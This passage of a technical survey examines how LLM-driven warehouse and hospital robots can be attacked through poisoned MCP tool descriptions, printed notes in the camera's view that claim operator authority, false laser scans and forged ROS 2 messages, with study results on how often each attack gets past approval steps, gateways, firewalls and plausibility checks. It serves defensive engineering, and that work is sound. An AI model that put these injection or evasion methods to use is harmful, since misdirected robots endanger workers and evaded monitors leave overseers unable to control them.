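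*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest models. It reports tests of four tool-poisoning attacks on seven hosts in November 2025. Four of the hosts ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 28 combinations of attack and host, the host or its model stopped the attack in 16 and partly stopped it in 7, and the attack succeeded in 5. Four of the five successes were on Cursor. The study gives one verdict for each combination instead of a success rate, so it doesn't show how often an attack that failed once would work on another try.

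Much of the protection came from the model refusing to carry out the attacks. Five of the seven hosts didn't scan tool descriptions at all, and the other two did so only partly. The attacks included reading secret files and running downloaded programs, which a model with safety training can recognise as suspicious. A bay number that differs from the worker's request is much harder to recognise, so these results may overstate how well a robot would be protected.

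Newer models have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, and none of these three studies shows how current ones respond. They may well recognise more poisoned descriptions, but any improvement would have to hold over long jobs. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe later benchmarks, such as MCP-SafetyBench, that test whole conversations, and report that safety declines as tasks grow longer and involve more servers. Both conditions apply to a robot that works a full shift with several servers connected.

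### Approval before a tool runs

A person who approves each call could in principle catch the delivery to bay 4. Most of the MCP applications that Majeed and colleagues examined don't offer this protection. The most common setup, found in 40.0% of them, had a log and a list of enabled tools but no approval step. Another 20.0% had neither a list nor an approval step, so the model could call any tool on any connected server.

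A list of enabled tools doesn't stop the attack through the stock server, because the attack uses only `navigate_to`, which the operator has to enable for the robot to work. A log records the wrong destination, but only after the model has sent the robot there.

Approval steps also have weaknesses. Huang and colleagues found that Claude Desktop's approval window displayed every parameter, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. People who approve many calls also get used to clicking without reading. Suppose the warehouse robot makes 100 trips a day and each trip takes six tool calls. If every call needs approval, a worker has to answer 600 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless.

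A better design would ask the worker once per trip, before the robot moves, and skip calls that only read data. It would also show "bay 4" instead of coordinates, because few people would notice that (12.0, 7.5) is the wrong place. The need for this check is growing. Majeed and colleagues cite a study of 177,436 public tools, in which tools that change something outside the model rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026.

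### Evidence from office and coding agents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from software that handles files, messages and code, and the following three studies did not include attacks on robots. Zhao and colleagues tested a chat application, a code editor and a general-purpose host. Huang and colleagues tested chat programs, coding assistants and a tool for building workflows. Of the applications Majeed and colleagues examined, 59.5% were for general use and 15.8% were for software development. The next largest groups were for security, research and finance.

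The attack should work the same way on robots, because a model reads the description of a driving tool as it reads that of an email tool, but the success rates may differ. A robot's host has its own system prompt, and in the test with GPT-4o, changing the prompt alone turned near-certain success into near-certain failure. A robot may also have a motion planner and a controller that reject some of the resulting calls, whereas MCPTox counted an attack as successful once the model had made the call.

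Little research on robots covers this area. For their survey, Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to 15 August 2026. They classified each attack by the first boundary it crossed and noted the other parts of the system it affected. Middleware, networks and external services appeared in only 6 of the attack records and 2 of the defence records. Tools and other action interfaces, which they counted separately, appeared in 29 of the attack records, but many of those concern jailbreaks or models that output motion directly, rather than a malicious MCP server.

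Liu and colleagues caution that these counts measure researchers' interest, not how often attacks happen. A low count could mean that the danger is small or that few people have studied it. The middleware and network defences they describe check the structure of commands or detect intercepted traffic, so they would not catch a well-formed call that sends the bin to bay 4.

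## Where protection against protocol attacks should sit

Engineers disagree about who should stop attacks that arrive through MCP. The protocol's maintainers can write rules for every client and server. An operator can install a gateway, a program that all messages to the servers must pass through. Or the developer of the robot's own server can build the protection into that server, which is the last program to handle a tool call before it becomes a goal for Nav2.

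Maloyan and Namiot (2026) argue for changing the protocol. In January they reported three weaknesses in its design: servers can claim any permissions without proof, they can send prompts to the client's model without anyone verifying the origin, and a host with several servers implicitly extends its trust from one to another. No single developer can fix these. Even if a developer writes the robot server carefully, the model still reads text from the stock server.

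### What the July 2026 revision prevents

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 removed sessions, which eliminated one way to take over another user's connection. *The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the security company Akamai, explains that an attacker could previously use a stolen session ID to impersonate the user.

Sessions were also unreliable because clients used them differently. In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, the proposal behind the removal of sessions, Alexander (2026) reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one open until they closed. Suppose a robot server had reserved the robot for one session so that two clients couldn't drive it at once. ChatGPT would have lost the reservation before its next call, while a desktop application would have kept it across every conversation in the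 window.

The revision also stops servers from sending prompts to the client whenever they like. A compromised stock server could previously have asked a worker to confirm something at any moment. Now, as the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, explains, a server can ask only while it is processing a request from the client. It returns an incomplete result that contains its question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. If aisle 2 were closed, the robot server could reply like this:

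```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_route": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "message": "Aisle 2 is closed. Take the longer route to bay 3?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "confirm": { "type": "boolean" } }
          }
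        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "(sealed text that only the server can read)"
  }
}
```

This helps less against an attacker willing to wait, because a malicious stock server can put its misleading question in its reply to the next stock query. In a busy warehouse, that query may be a minute away.

The maintainers also adopted a deprecation policy. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, breaking changes could previously arrive without warning. Features marked for removal now stay for at least twelve months, which gives a robot's operator time to test an update before a planned shutdown. But the policy also keeps risky features available. Sampling, which lets a server ask the client's model to generate text, will keep working until at least July 2027, although Maloyan and Namiot identified it as a weakness. The changes listed in Model Context Protocol (2026) do not address unproven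 permissions or trust that spreads between servers.

### Access tokens for the robot

MCP's rules on authorisation follow OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving a program limited access without handing it a password. In the warehouse, it would work as follows:

1. A worker signs in to an authorisation server that the site trusts.
2. The authorisation server gives the host a short-lived access token, which names the robot server as the only place to use it.
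3. The client sends the token with every request.
4. The robot server checks the token and rejects any that doesn't name it.

If the stock server steals the token the host sends it, the robot server will refuse that token. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids servers from passing a client's token to another service and requires clients to use PKCE. With PKCE, the client creates a secret when it starts to sign in and must prove it knows that secret when it collects the token, so an attacker can't use an intercepted sign-in code.

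Much of this is older than the July revision. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, notes that clients have had to name the intended server since June 2025. The revision added a check on who issued a sign-in response, which protects a client that uses several authorisation servers if an attacker controls one of them. It also tied each client's credentials to the authorisation server that issued them.

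Zavodchik and colleagues write that the update requires a move to strict OAuth 2.1, but authorisation remains optional in MCP, so the rules apply only to servers that use it. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) cites a late-April scan that found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet. A robot server among them without authentication would accept commands from anyone.

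Token checks also can't detect that a poisoned description has misled the model. The host holds a valid token for the robot server, so its call to drive to bay 4 has the right credentials.

### What the revision leaves to developers

Zavodchik and colleagues argue that the revision moves security work from the protocol to server developers. Akamai sells products for this purpose, and the analysis predates the final release, but the specification supports much of their argument.

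The largest change is that a server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the client a handle, such as `job_81f3`, which the model includes in later calls. Anyone who can read the conversation can copy a handle. According to Kale, a handle that an attacker plants or reads through prompt injection is a valid credential, which is true if the server has no authentication. Servers with authentication can follow Alexander's advice to check on every call that the handle belongs to the user who presents it, which makes a stolen handle useless to anyone else. This check still wouldn't detect a swap between two robots that the same worker is allowed to drive.

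The sealed text in `requestState` carries a similar risk, because the client stores it and sends it back. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* tells servers to treat it as if an attacker had written it. If the text affects what the server allows, the server must protect it, for example with a code calculated from the text and a secret key, so it can detect any change. The text should also include the user, an expiry time and a summary of the original request. A worker's approval of a trip to bay 3 then can't authorise one to bay 4. The approval could still start the same trip twice unless the server records used approvals.

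Zavodchik and colleagues object that the specification leaves developers to build this protection themselves. The official Python library now provides part of it by sealing each outgoing value and verifying what comes back, according to Model Context Protocol's *request_state*. Handles have no such support, because the protocol treats them as ordinary text.

The robot server also should not rely on the `_meta` field for permissions. The field carries the client's name and can carry other details, none of them signed. If the server allowed a higher speed to a client named "maintenance console", any client could claim that name. The server should take permissions from the verified token instead.

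Requests sent over HTTP now repeat the method and the tool's name in headers so that a gateway can sort them without reading the message body. If a header names a harmless tool that reads the battery level while the body calls `navigate_to`, a gateway that reads only headers would let the call through. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires the server to compare the headers with the body and reject any mismatch. Servers built for older versions don't make this comparison, so the specification advises gateways that rely on headers to refuse requests that use those versions.

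A developer can also have individual parameters copied into headers, but only if they are text, whole numbers or true-or-false values. The type `number`, which `navigate_to` uses for its coordinates and speed, isn't allowed. A gateway that reads only headers could therefore block `go_to_bay` for bay 4 but couldn't enforce a limit of 1.0 m/s on `navigate_to`. To enforce that limit, the gateway would have to read the body, or the developer would have to express the speed in whole millimetres per second.

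### A robot's state outlasts the request

The documents on the July revision use examples such as shopping baskets and databases, so its consequences for robots have to be inferred. A robot still has a physical state when the protocol is stateless. Between two requests, it may be moving, holding a bin or standing in a doorway, and another client or a person may have changed any of this.

The server has to read the robot's sensors before every action, even when the client returns information that the server supplied. A valid seal on `requestState` proves that the server wrote the information, but not that it is still true. Suppose the server records that aisle 1 is clear, asks the worker to approve the longer route, and gets an answer 20 seconds later. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s could have covered 32 m, possibly into the aisle.

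Repeated requests are a further hazard. If the connection breaks during a call, the client has to send the request again under a new ID, so the server can't use the ID to recognise the repeat. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* cites US National Security Agency guidance that MCP doesn't itself ensure that repeating a request is harmless. That depends on the tool. Sending a robot to bay 3 twice leaves it in bay 3. But suppose a tool drives the robot forward by 1 m, a shelf is 1.5 m ahead, and the Wi-Fi fails after 0.6 m. The server stops the robot, the client repeats the call, and the robot tries to drive 1.6 m in total, which would take it into the shelf.

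If the connection fails while a server is streaming its reply to a call, the specification says the server must treat the closed stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical. Stopping promptly suits a robot in an empty aisle, but a robot that is pouring water should first bring the jug upright. Long jobs can instead use the protocol's optional Tasks extension, in which the client asks for progress from time to time. A trip that runs as a task could continue after the client disconnects, so the robot would need its own rule for when to abandon the trip.

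Statelessness also lets any copy of a server answer any request. This is useful for a website, but two copies that control the same robot could both find it idle and send it to different bays. The sketch below shows one way to handle these problems. In it, an earlier call has already created the job and stored its destination.

```python
def start_job(caller, job_id):
    with robot_lock:                    # one lock for all copies of the server
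        job = jobs.get(job_id)
        if job is None or job.owner != caller:
            return error("Unknown job")
        if job.finished:
            return job.result           # a repeated request moves nothing
        state = robot.read_sensors()    # never taken from the request
        if not is_safe(job.bay, state):
            return error("Blocked: the route is not clear")
        return drive(job)
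```

A stop command must not wait for this lock.

The pouring robot's safeguard, which withheld the tools that move the arm until the task was clear, needs a new design because a server may no longer change its tool list as a side effect of another call. The server could instead list the arm tools from the start but require a task handle to use them, and issue that handle only after the user has clarified the task. Alternatively, the host could hide the tools from the model.

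### Wrappers and gateways

Some operators can't wait for every developer to do this work. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* introduces mcp-context-protector, a wrapper that runs between a host and one server and needs no changes to either. When a user installs a server, the wrapper blocks everything until they have read and approved the server's instructions, tool descriptions and parameters. It stores the approved version and later blocks any tool whose description changes, or the whole server if its general instructions change.

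In the warehouse, this would stop a stock server that worked properly for months before a false site rule was added to its description. A scanner that examined only the first version would have missed the change. But the wrapper compares text, so a server whose code changed while its description stayed the same would pass. The wrapper presumably also has to launch a local server to read its descriptions, so malicious start-up code could run before the review.

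The wrapper can also pass each tool result to a separate program that looks for prompt injection, and hold back suspicious results until a person releases them. This filter can't catch a false bay number, because the number contains no instruction. Trail of Bits acknowledges that the wrapper can't read the conversation, so it can't judge whether a call matches what the user wanted. It also warns that people who review frequent changes will start to miss things, and suggests that security engineers review those changes centrally. Trail of Bits reports no detection rates in the announcement.

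A rival proposal, the Extended Tool Definition Interface, would make signed tool definitions part of the protocol itself. That could protect everyone, but only after host and server developers adopt it and set up key management.

A gateway can apply such rules to many servers at once. Kale argues that without sessions, the gateway has to inspect every call, not just the start of a connection. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for gateways, requires every component to refuse a request if an error occurs. This is a sensible default for a database, but a robot needs an exception for requests to stop, which the gateway would otherwise also refuse.

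### InfrastructureSentinel

*InfrastructureSentinel*, by Kumar, Tripathy and colleagues, describes a more ambitious gateway, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise built for AI agents that manage data centres. Administrators write policies in plain English, and a separate language model, the guardian, applies them at four points. It checks the user's message, then the tools the agent plans to call, then each call just before it runs. Afterwards, it reviews the outcome and writes a log. The check before each call uses current information about the system, because an action that was safe when the guardian approved the plan may no longer be safe.

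Kumar and colleagues compared their system with an agent that had no guard and with one that used a single model as a filter. The table shows the percentage of attacks each set-up detected. They give only lower bounds for their own system.

| Attack | No guard | Single filter | InfrastructureSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 5 | 60 | over 90 |
| Prompt injection through outside data | 2 | 25 | over 85 |
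| Tool poisoning | 10 | 15 | over 88 |
| Harmful commands in a tool's parameters | 15 | 50 | over 76 |
| Breach of a rule that depends on context | 0 | 20 | over 50 |

The last row is the most relevant to robots. It covers requests that are harmless in themselves but break a rule about the time, the user's role or the state of the system, such as deleting large amounts of data on a weekday. Driving into an occupied aisle is a similar case. The guardian may have missed almost half of the violations in this row.

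The paper doesn't give the number of attacks or name the guardian model, so these figures are hard to compare with other results. Kumar and colleagues also report that the system blocked fewer than 10% of legitimate requests. A warehouse robot that makes 600 harmless calls a day could therefore have almost 60 of them blocked.

### Which attacks have a defence

To find gaps in protection across the whole field, Rostamzadeh and colleagues listed 49 attacks on MCP and assigned each to the part of the system that could stop it earliest: the model, host, client, server, network, or the registries that distribute servers. They worked out which of 13 defences could address each attack. The table shows how many defences could address each of five attacks.

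| Attack | Where to stop it first | Defences that cover it, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Registry | 11 |
| The flaw in mcp-remote that lets a server run commands | Client | 2 |
| Someone alters messages on the network | Network | 1 |
| A server's address leads to an attacker's machine | Network | 1 |
| False results redirect the agent's sequence of steps | Host | 0 |

Most of these tools focus on tool descriptions, which are easy to collect and scan. Only a gateway from Lasso Security covers either network attack, and it is one of the two tools that don't cover tool poisoning. An operator who buys a single product will therefore leave tool poisoning or both network attacks uncovered.

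The counts record which attacks a defence's design could address, not how often it works. Rostamzadeh and colleagues list MCP-Scan as covering tool poisoning, but it missed more than half of the poisoned descriptions in Zhao and colleagues' test. Rostamzadeh and colleagues' summary percentages also conflict with their detailed results. In the summary, one product covers every registry attack, but in the detailed results no product covers all six.

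### Choosing a position for a robot

The dispute between protocol, gateway and server tends to leave out the host. Rostamzadeh and colleagues make stronger checks there one of three priorities, alongside more secure network connections and better control over where servers and their updates come from. Each position has different information:

| Position | What it can check | What it has no information about |
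|---|---|---|
| Protocol rules | The caller's identity and the form of the message | Whether a description or result is true |
| Wrapper or gateway | Messages that pass through it, and changes to descriptions | The scene, and often the conversation |
| Host | The worker's words, all tool descriptions and each proposed call | The scene, except through tool results |
| Robot's server | Its own calls and the robot's sensors | The text that led the model to make a call |

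In the attack that sends a bin to bay 4, the stock server can follow every rule of the protocol. A wrapper helps if the false text appeared after the first review. The robot server's checks pass because the token is valid, the bay exists and the route is clear. Only the host has both the worker's request for bay 3 and the call for bay 4, so it is the best place to compare them.

The host is also the most exposed position, because it runs the model and often the outside servers' code. An attacker who takes over the host's computer through a flaw like the one in mcp-remote can switch off the host's comparison and use its token. The robot server should therefore run on a separate computer and apply its limits as if an attacker already controlled the host. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* similarly argues that MCP operators in general need controls beyond the gateway, at the earliest points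 they can trust.

A gateway adds little for a robot that uses no outside servers, because the robot's own server can do nearly everything the gateway would, with better information. A gateway is worthwhile when a site connects many robots to many servers, because one team can then review every tool description and remove a bad server from all the robots at once. Even then, the gateway can't detect whether someone is standing in a given aisle, so the limits that protect people have to stay in the robot's server and controller.

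## Whether the safety check can trust its data about the world

The limits in the robot's server and controller protect people only if the robot has accurate data about where those people are. Each kind of check compares an action with data about the robot and its surroundings, such as a list of objects, a map of regions or a measured distance. Ordinary perception errors can make that data wrong. An attacker can also interfere by using text that the model reads as an instruction or by sending false messages inside the robot's own network.

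### Errors without an attacker

On Hong and colleagues' robot, the arm once collided because the software had misjudged an object's position near the edge of the camera's view. A barrier function can allow for such errors if engineers know how large they get. Suppose the software estimates the robot's margin to a person as $\hat h$, with an error of at most $e$. The true margin is then at least $\hat h - e$, and the limit on the robot's approach speed becomes

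$$v \leq \alpha(\hat h - e) - w,$$

where $w$ is the speed at which the person walks towards the robot and $\alpha$ sets how early the robot slows down. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, an estimated margin of 1.0 m and a person standing still, an error of up to 0.3 m lowers the limit from 0.5 m/s to 0.35 m/s. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies this idea to the robot's whole state. It shrinks the safe set so that whenever the estimated state is inside the smaller set, the true state is inside the original one.

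The hard part is finding the error bound $e$. *GUARDIAN* (2026), a safety filter for robots that use a neural network to estimate their state, assumes that engineers can establish the bound by calibrating the network after training. But *ATOM-CBF* (2025) explains that the usual robust filters need a fixed bound, while a learned perception system's error changes with the situation in an unknown way. Calibrating a camera in good light is weak evidence of how large the error will be in dust or low sun. If the software overestimates the margin by 0.6 m and the filter allows for only 0.3 m, the robot can come within 0.2 m of a worker instead of staying 0.5 m away. A bound on distance error doesn't help when the software fails to detect a worker, because there is then no distance estimate to correct.

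### What each check does with false data

The same false fact affects the three kinds of check differently:

| False data | Tool interface | Plan check | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list includes a bin that someone has taken away | Accepts a call to pick it up | Treats the pick-up as possible | Keeps the robot away from an empty space |
| A worker in aisle 2 is missing | Allows the trip, because the bay exists | Has no reason to forbid aisle 2 | Has no barrier around the worker |
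| A worker appears in the wrong place | Allows the trip | Forbids the wrong aisle if the error is large | Keeps its distance from the wrong place |

A plan check tolerates small position errors better than a barrier function does. If the software records a worker 0.5 m from their true position, the worker is usually still in the same aisle, so a rule against entering that aisle still works. But the same error can be as large as the minimum distance that a barrier function enforces. RoboGuard's theorem and the barrier condition don't account for this error, because both apply to the worker's position in the data.

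Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure. The robot may respond to both in the same way, but engineers have to prepare for them differently, because calibration measures errors that happen by chance and an attacker will look for an error outside the measured bound.

### Text that the planner obeys

Anyone who can put up a sign where a robot's camera will see it can send text to the planner. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) explains that such text arrives with the sensor data and leaves the user's instruction unchanged. A filter that reads only the instruction therefore can't catch it.

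Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how often this works and tested three defences. They photographed a table with fruit, vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note, then asked models to plan a robot arm's next move. They used 20 misleading notes and three arrangements of the table, but no robot carried out the plans.

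The first defence was a warning in the prompt to ignore text in the scene. The second was a separate call asking the same model whether the plan followed the command. The third used software to find text in the photograph and cover it before the model received the image. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the plan followed the note's instructions.

| Model | No defence | Warning | Second call | Text covered |
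|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.4 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while notes that claimed the authority of an operator or a safety system worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the command. Gemini was more vulnerable when the command stated the sorting rule, because some notes replaced that rule with another. It followed the notes in 41% of those trials, compared with 21% when the command only named a basket. These models are no longer the newest, but the pattern is still useful.

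In nearly every successful attack, the model mentioned the note in its reasoning. The success rate is therefore roughly

$$P(\text{mentions the note}) \times P(\text{obeys it} \mid \text{mentions it}).$$

For GPT-4o this is 35.1% × 76.7%, or about 27%, and for Qwen it is 24.2% × 20.7%, or about 5%. Qwen mentioned the notes somewhat less often than GPT-4o, but the larger difference was that it usually didn't obey them.

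The second call received the same photograph, so the note could mislead it too. Most of the remaining failures involved notes that claimed authority. If the command names a basket, a comparison in ordinary code, like the one for bay names, would keep the note from affecting the check.

Covering the text stopped every attack in 5,400 trials, but those trials reused 60 photographs with a printed note in a standard position. They are weak evidence that covering would also stop attacks that use handwriting or signs at an angle. Samarakoon and colleagues acknowledge that covering text also removes information the robot may need. The warehouse robot, for example, couldn't read the number above bay 3. A separate program could read the sign and pass on only a bay number, as with the stock data, but an attacker could still hang the wrong number above a bay.

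### RIPA's firewall

*RIPA* tests a defence that leaves text readable. In a simulation, a wheeled robot read labels on objects and asked a language model which of two zones to drive to. Without a defence, labels with an added instruction sent the robot to the wrong zone in 83.5% of runs, averaged over five models. Larger models weren't reliably safer. The smallest of the five and one with 70 billion parameters both followed the added instruction every time.

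The defence is a firewall with two stages:

1. Ordinary code searches each message for known signs of prompt injection. It passes messages that have none and immediately blocks any message that names both zones.
2. A separate language model classifies the other suspicious messages as safe or malicious. If an error occurs, the firewall blocks the message.

The firewall stopped every attack of the kinds it was designed for and blocked none of 20 harmless commands. With so few commands, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 14%. Each of the 20 named only one zone. Warehouse commands often name two, such as "take the bin from zone A to zone B", and the firewall would block them.

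The test then used 19 disguised messages, 30 times each, and the attack succeeded in 58 of the 570 trials, or 10.2%. Two of the messages produced all 58 successes, one in all 30 of its trials and the other in 28 of 30. The average understates the danger because an attacker who discovered either message would use it every time.

In all 58 cases, the code in stage 1 passed the message as clean, so the language model in stage 2 never examined it. The protection therefore depended on how complete stage 1's list of suspicious patterns was. Three other messages also got through the firewall, but the planner didn't follow them. Sending every message to the language model would remove the dependence on the list, but it would require an extra model call each time, and an attacker could then try to mislead that model as well.

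### False facts in the planner's input

The firewall examines text from labels and speech, but laser data bypass it. Software turns each scan into a short description of which directions are blocked and adds it to the planner's standing instructions. When another program supplied false scans, the model in this test turned or stopped as the attacker intended in all 90 runs. A check on the resulting command would have found nothing wrong, because turning away from an obstacle is the right response to such a scan.

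Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, studied false records that are correctly formatted and contain no instruction. In three simulated environments, planners adopted the attacker's goal in 79% to 99% of cases on average, depending on the model, but the simulated robots achieved it in only 46% to 48%. The difference came from ordinary failures, such as an object out of reach, and not from any safety check, so a more capable robot would probably complete more of the plans. The group also made a real humanoid robot leave its route, but they wrote the description of its surroundings by hand.

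In one set of tests, the planner adopted the attacker's goal every time under the full attack, but only 37.5% of the time when the researchers removed the part that kept the false records consistent with each other. Storing related facts in separate components could therefore help, because an attacker would have to change several components at once.

### Certificates and encryption in ROS 2

To send false laser data, a program must be able to publish to the `/scan` topic. ROS 2 topics are open by default because they normally run over the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industry messaging standard. According to *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), DDS lets any program join without authentication unless an operator changes this. Such a program could also drive the wheels directly, but *RIPA* notes that false scans are harder to notice because the logs show a robot responding sensibly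 to obstacles.

*SROS2* (2022) introduced tools that set up the security features of DDS. For each program or group of programs, they create a certificate that proves its identity and a signed file that lists what it may publish and read. They also encrypt all DDS traffic by default. An engineer could then reserve `/scan` for the laser scanner's driver, just as they could reserve `/cmd_vel` for the speed check. If an operator gave every program the same certificate and permissions, any compromised program could publish false scans.

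The current ROS documentation says that security is off until an operator enables it. Even then, a program with faulty security files starts without protection unless the operator also requires strict enforcement. This takes two settings:

```bash
export ROS_SECURITY_ENABLE=true
export ROS_SECURITY_STRATEGY=Enforce
```

Without the `Enforce` setting, a mistake that affects every program could leave the whole robot unprotected while it appears to work normally.

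### Genuine messages with false contents

A valid certificate shows which program sent a message, and encryption protects the message on the way, but neither shows that the message describes the physical world accurately. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on a robot arm with SROS 2 enabled. The attacker controls a software package that the operator has installed and uses it to change messages before ROS 2 signs and encrypts them, so the receiving computer gets a false message with valid credentials. In 100 runs with SROS 2 and 100 without, the arm carried out an unauthorised action while the operator's display showed the planned task.

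Operators install a lot of software from publishers they don't know. Of 74.7 million downloads of ROS container images (ready-made software packages), about 10% were of images from outside the major verified publishers. Shen and colleagues show how an attacker could distribute a malicious image, though they don't suggest that the images in this 10% are malicious.

The group also tested whether plausibility checks would detect the false readings, with 100 attacks against each check:

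| What the check tests | Attacks missed |
|---|---|
| Positions, speeds and forces stay within normal limits | 98% |
| The reported speed matches the change in position | 100% |
| The joints' small vibrations are related as in a real arm | 95% |
| The sequence of readings resembles real recordings | 87% |

The four checks together would have caught at most 20% of attacks (2 + 0 + 5 + 13), even if no two caught the same attack. The forged readings were convincing because they came from a simulation of the planned task with realistic vibrations added. When forgeries lacked the added vibrations and the links between readings, the checks on speed, vibration and sequence each caught between 87% and 95% of attacks. Plausibility checks are therefore useful against broken sensors and careless attackers, but not enough on their own.

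### Rosbridge's defaults

Rosbridge can weaken SROS 2 because it passes on messages from outside programs under its own ROS identity. If it has permission to publish to `/scan`, any client that can connect to it can send a false scan that reaches the robot as an authenticated message.

*Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) showed how exposed such systems once were. Three scans between December 2017 and January 2018 each found between 102 and 144 ROS systems open to the public internet, two of which belonged to the researchers themselves. A separate scan found 15 copies of rosbridge. With the owners' consent, the researchers viewed camera images from a robot at a US university and moved it. These systems ran ROS 1, so the counts don't describe today's robots, but rosbridge's defaults have changed little:

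| Protection | 2018 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Optional, off by default | Optional, off by default |
| Client authentication | Optional, off by default | Removed in August 2021 |
| Lists of permitted topics | Optional, off by default | Optional, off by default |

ROS Index, the public catalogue of ROS packages, lists the current defaults. According to the ROS changelog, rosbridge's developers removed authentication because few people used it and the package it relied on had no maintained version for ROS 2. An operator now has to add authentication in front of rosbridge, for instance with an encrypted tunnel. In May 2026, rosbridge gained separate lists for reading and writing, so an operator can now let a client read `/scan` without letting it publish there.

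### Deciding which data to act on

A second sensor helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss a worker once in 1,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, both miss the worker once in a million encounters. But if steam hides the worker from both once in 10,000 encounters, they fail together about 100 times as often. Two sensors connected to the same computer also give little protection against an attacker who controls that computer.

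When the sensors disagree about the distance to a person, the controller can use the smaller margin:

$$h = \min(h_{\text{camera}},\ h_{\text{laser}}).$$

If the robot stops whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker has to falsify both sensors to hide a worker but only one to stop the robot. This rule usually suits a wheeled robot, which can stop safely, but it combines the false alarms from both sensors. If each sensor reports a non-existent obstacle on 2% of trips, up to 4% of trips will include an unnecessary stop.

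*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes a way to keep operating during an attack. The software estimates the probability that each sensor is compromised and disables the suspicious ones. It also chooses movements that make it easier to tell which sensors are compromised. For example, a robot could turn slightly and check that the scan changes to match. This would expose a recording of old scans, but perhaps not a simulation that follows the robot's commands, like the one in the attack on the arm. Disabling the wrong sensor would be worse than stopping, because the robot would then rely on the false data.

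Some rules reduce false stops without identifying an attack. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes a controller that waits for an obstacle to persist briefly before emergency braking and slows down when its perception becomes unstable. Waiting is risky near people. If a robot moving at 0.8 m/s and a worker walking at 1.6 m/s approach each other, the gap between them shrinks by 0.48 m during a 0.2-second wait. The robot should therefore slow down at the first detection and wait only before a full emergency stop.

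Shen and colleagues propose moving the signature into the sensor. A trusted chip would sign each reading together with a number that increases with each reading, so software handling the data afterward could not forge a reading or reuse an old one. They haven't tested the design. It would leave motor commands unprotected, and if a reflection caused a scanner to measure the wrong distance, the chip would still sign it.

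Signed readings would also let a plan check consider the source of each fact. In the warehouse, the check could accept a report from any source that aisle 2 is blocked, but accept only the robot's own scanner reading as evidence that it is clear. A false result from an outside MCP server could then cause a detour but couldn't send the robot into an occupied aisle. Liu and colleagues list this kind of source tracking as future work. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey by Sabouri, rates protections for communication as ready for field use, but most defences for perception as still experimental.

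An engineer can avoid much of this problem for the most serious hazard, a collision with a person, by wiring a safety-rated laser scanner directly to the robot's stop circuit. The scanner's signal doesn't pass through ROS, rosbridge or the planner, so false messages there can't cancel the stop. The scanner can still miss a person, for example if its lens is dirty or the person is outside its field of view.

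## Whether a physically safe command is also an authorised one

A safety-rated scanner can keep the warehouse robot from hitting anyone while it carries a bin to the wrong bay. *AuthGuard-R*, a paper from September 2026, calls the deliberate version of the problem safety-compliant mission hijacking. A plan $P$ is hijacked in this sense if the robot can carry it out, the safety check accepts every step, and at least one step falls outside what the operator authorised:

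$$H(P) = X(P) \cdot S(P) \cdot (1 - A(P)),$$

where $X$, $S$ and $A$ equal 1 if the plan is executable, safe and authorised, and 0 otherwise.

In the paper's main example, an operator authorises a hospital robot to take a package of medicine to nurse station 101. On the way, the robot's camera captures a printed notice that station 101 is closed and that packages should go to station 103. The notice may be malicious, out of date or true. If the planner follows it, the robot drives safely to a place that nobody with authority chose. Similar attacks swap the object, extend the route into a private room, switch on a camera the task doesn't need, or keep the robot waiting with false warnings.

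Some writers use "authorisation" to mean safety clearance. In the literature review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), for example, a robot lacks authorisation when something blocks its view of the aisle. In this section, authorisation means permission from a person entitled to give it.

A plan check could in principle catch the wrong bay. RoboGuard's automaton could enforce `G(!goto(bay_4))` as easily as a rule about people, but somebody would have to replace that rule when the next bin goes to bay 4. Engineers can write one safety rule for many tasks, whereas what the robot is authorised to do changes with every job. The safety checks lack a trustworthy record of what the worker asked for.

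Conventional industrial control has the same gap. *OT Actuation Finality* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, points out that a validly signed command can still order the wrong action, and that most harmful commands stay below the level at which a plant's safety system trips. Haas, Ulz and Steger (2018) had already proposed authorising individual motor actions on industrial mobile robots to stop attackers from running false commands.

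### A signed record of the mission

AuthGuard-R works as follows:

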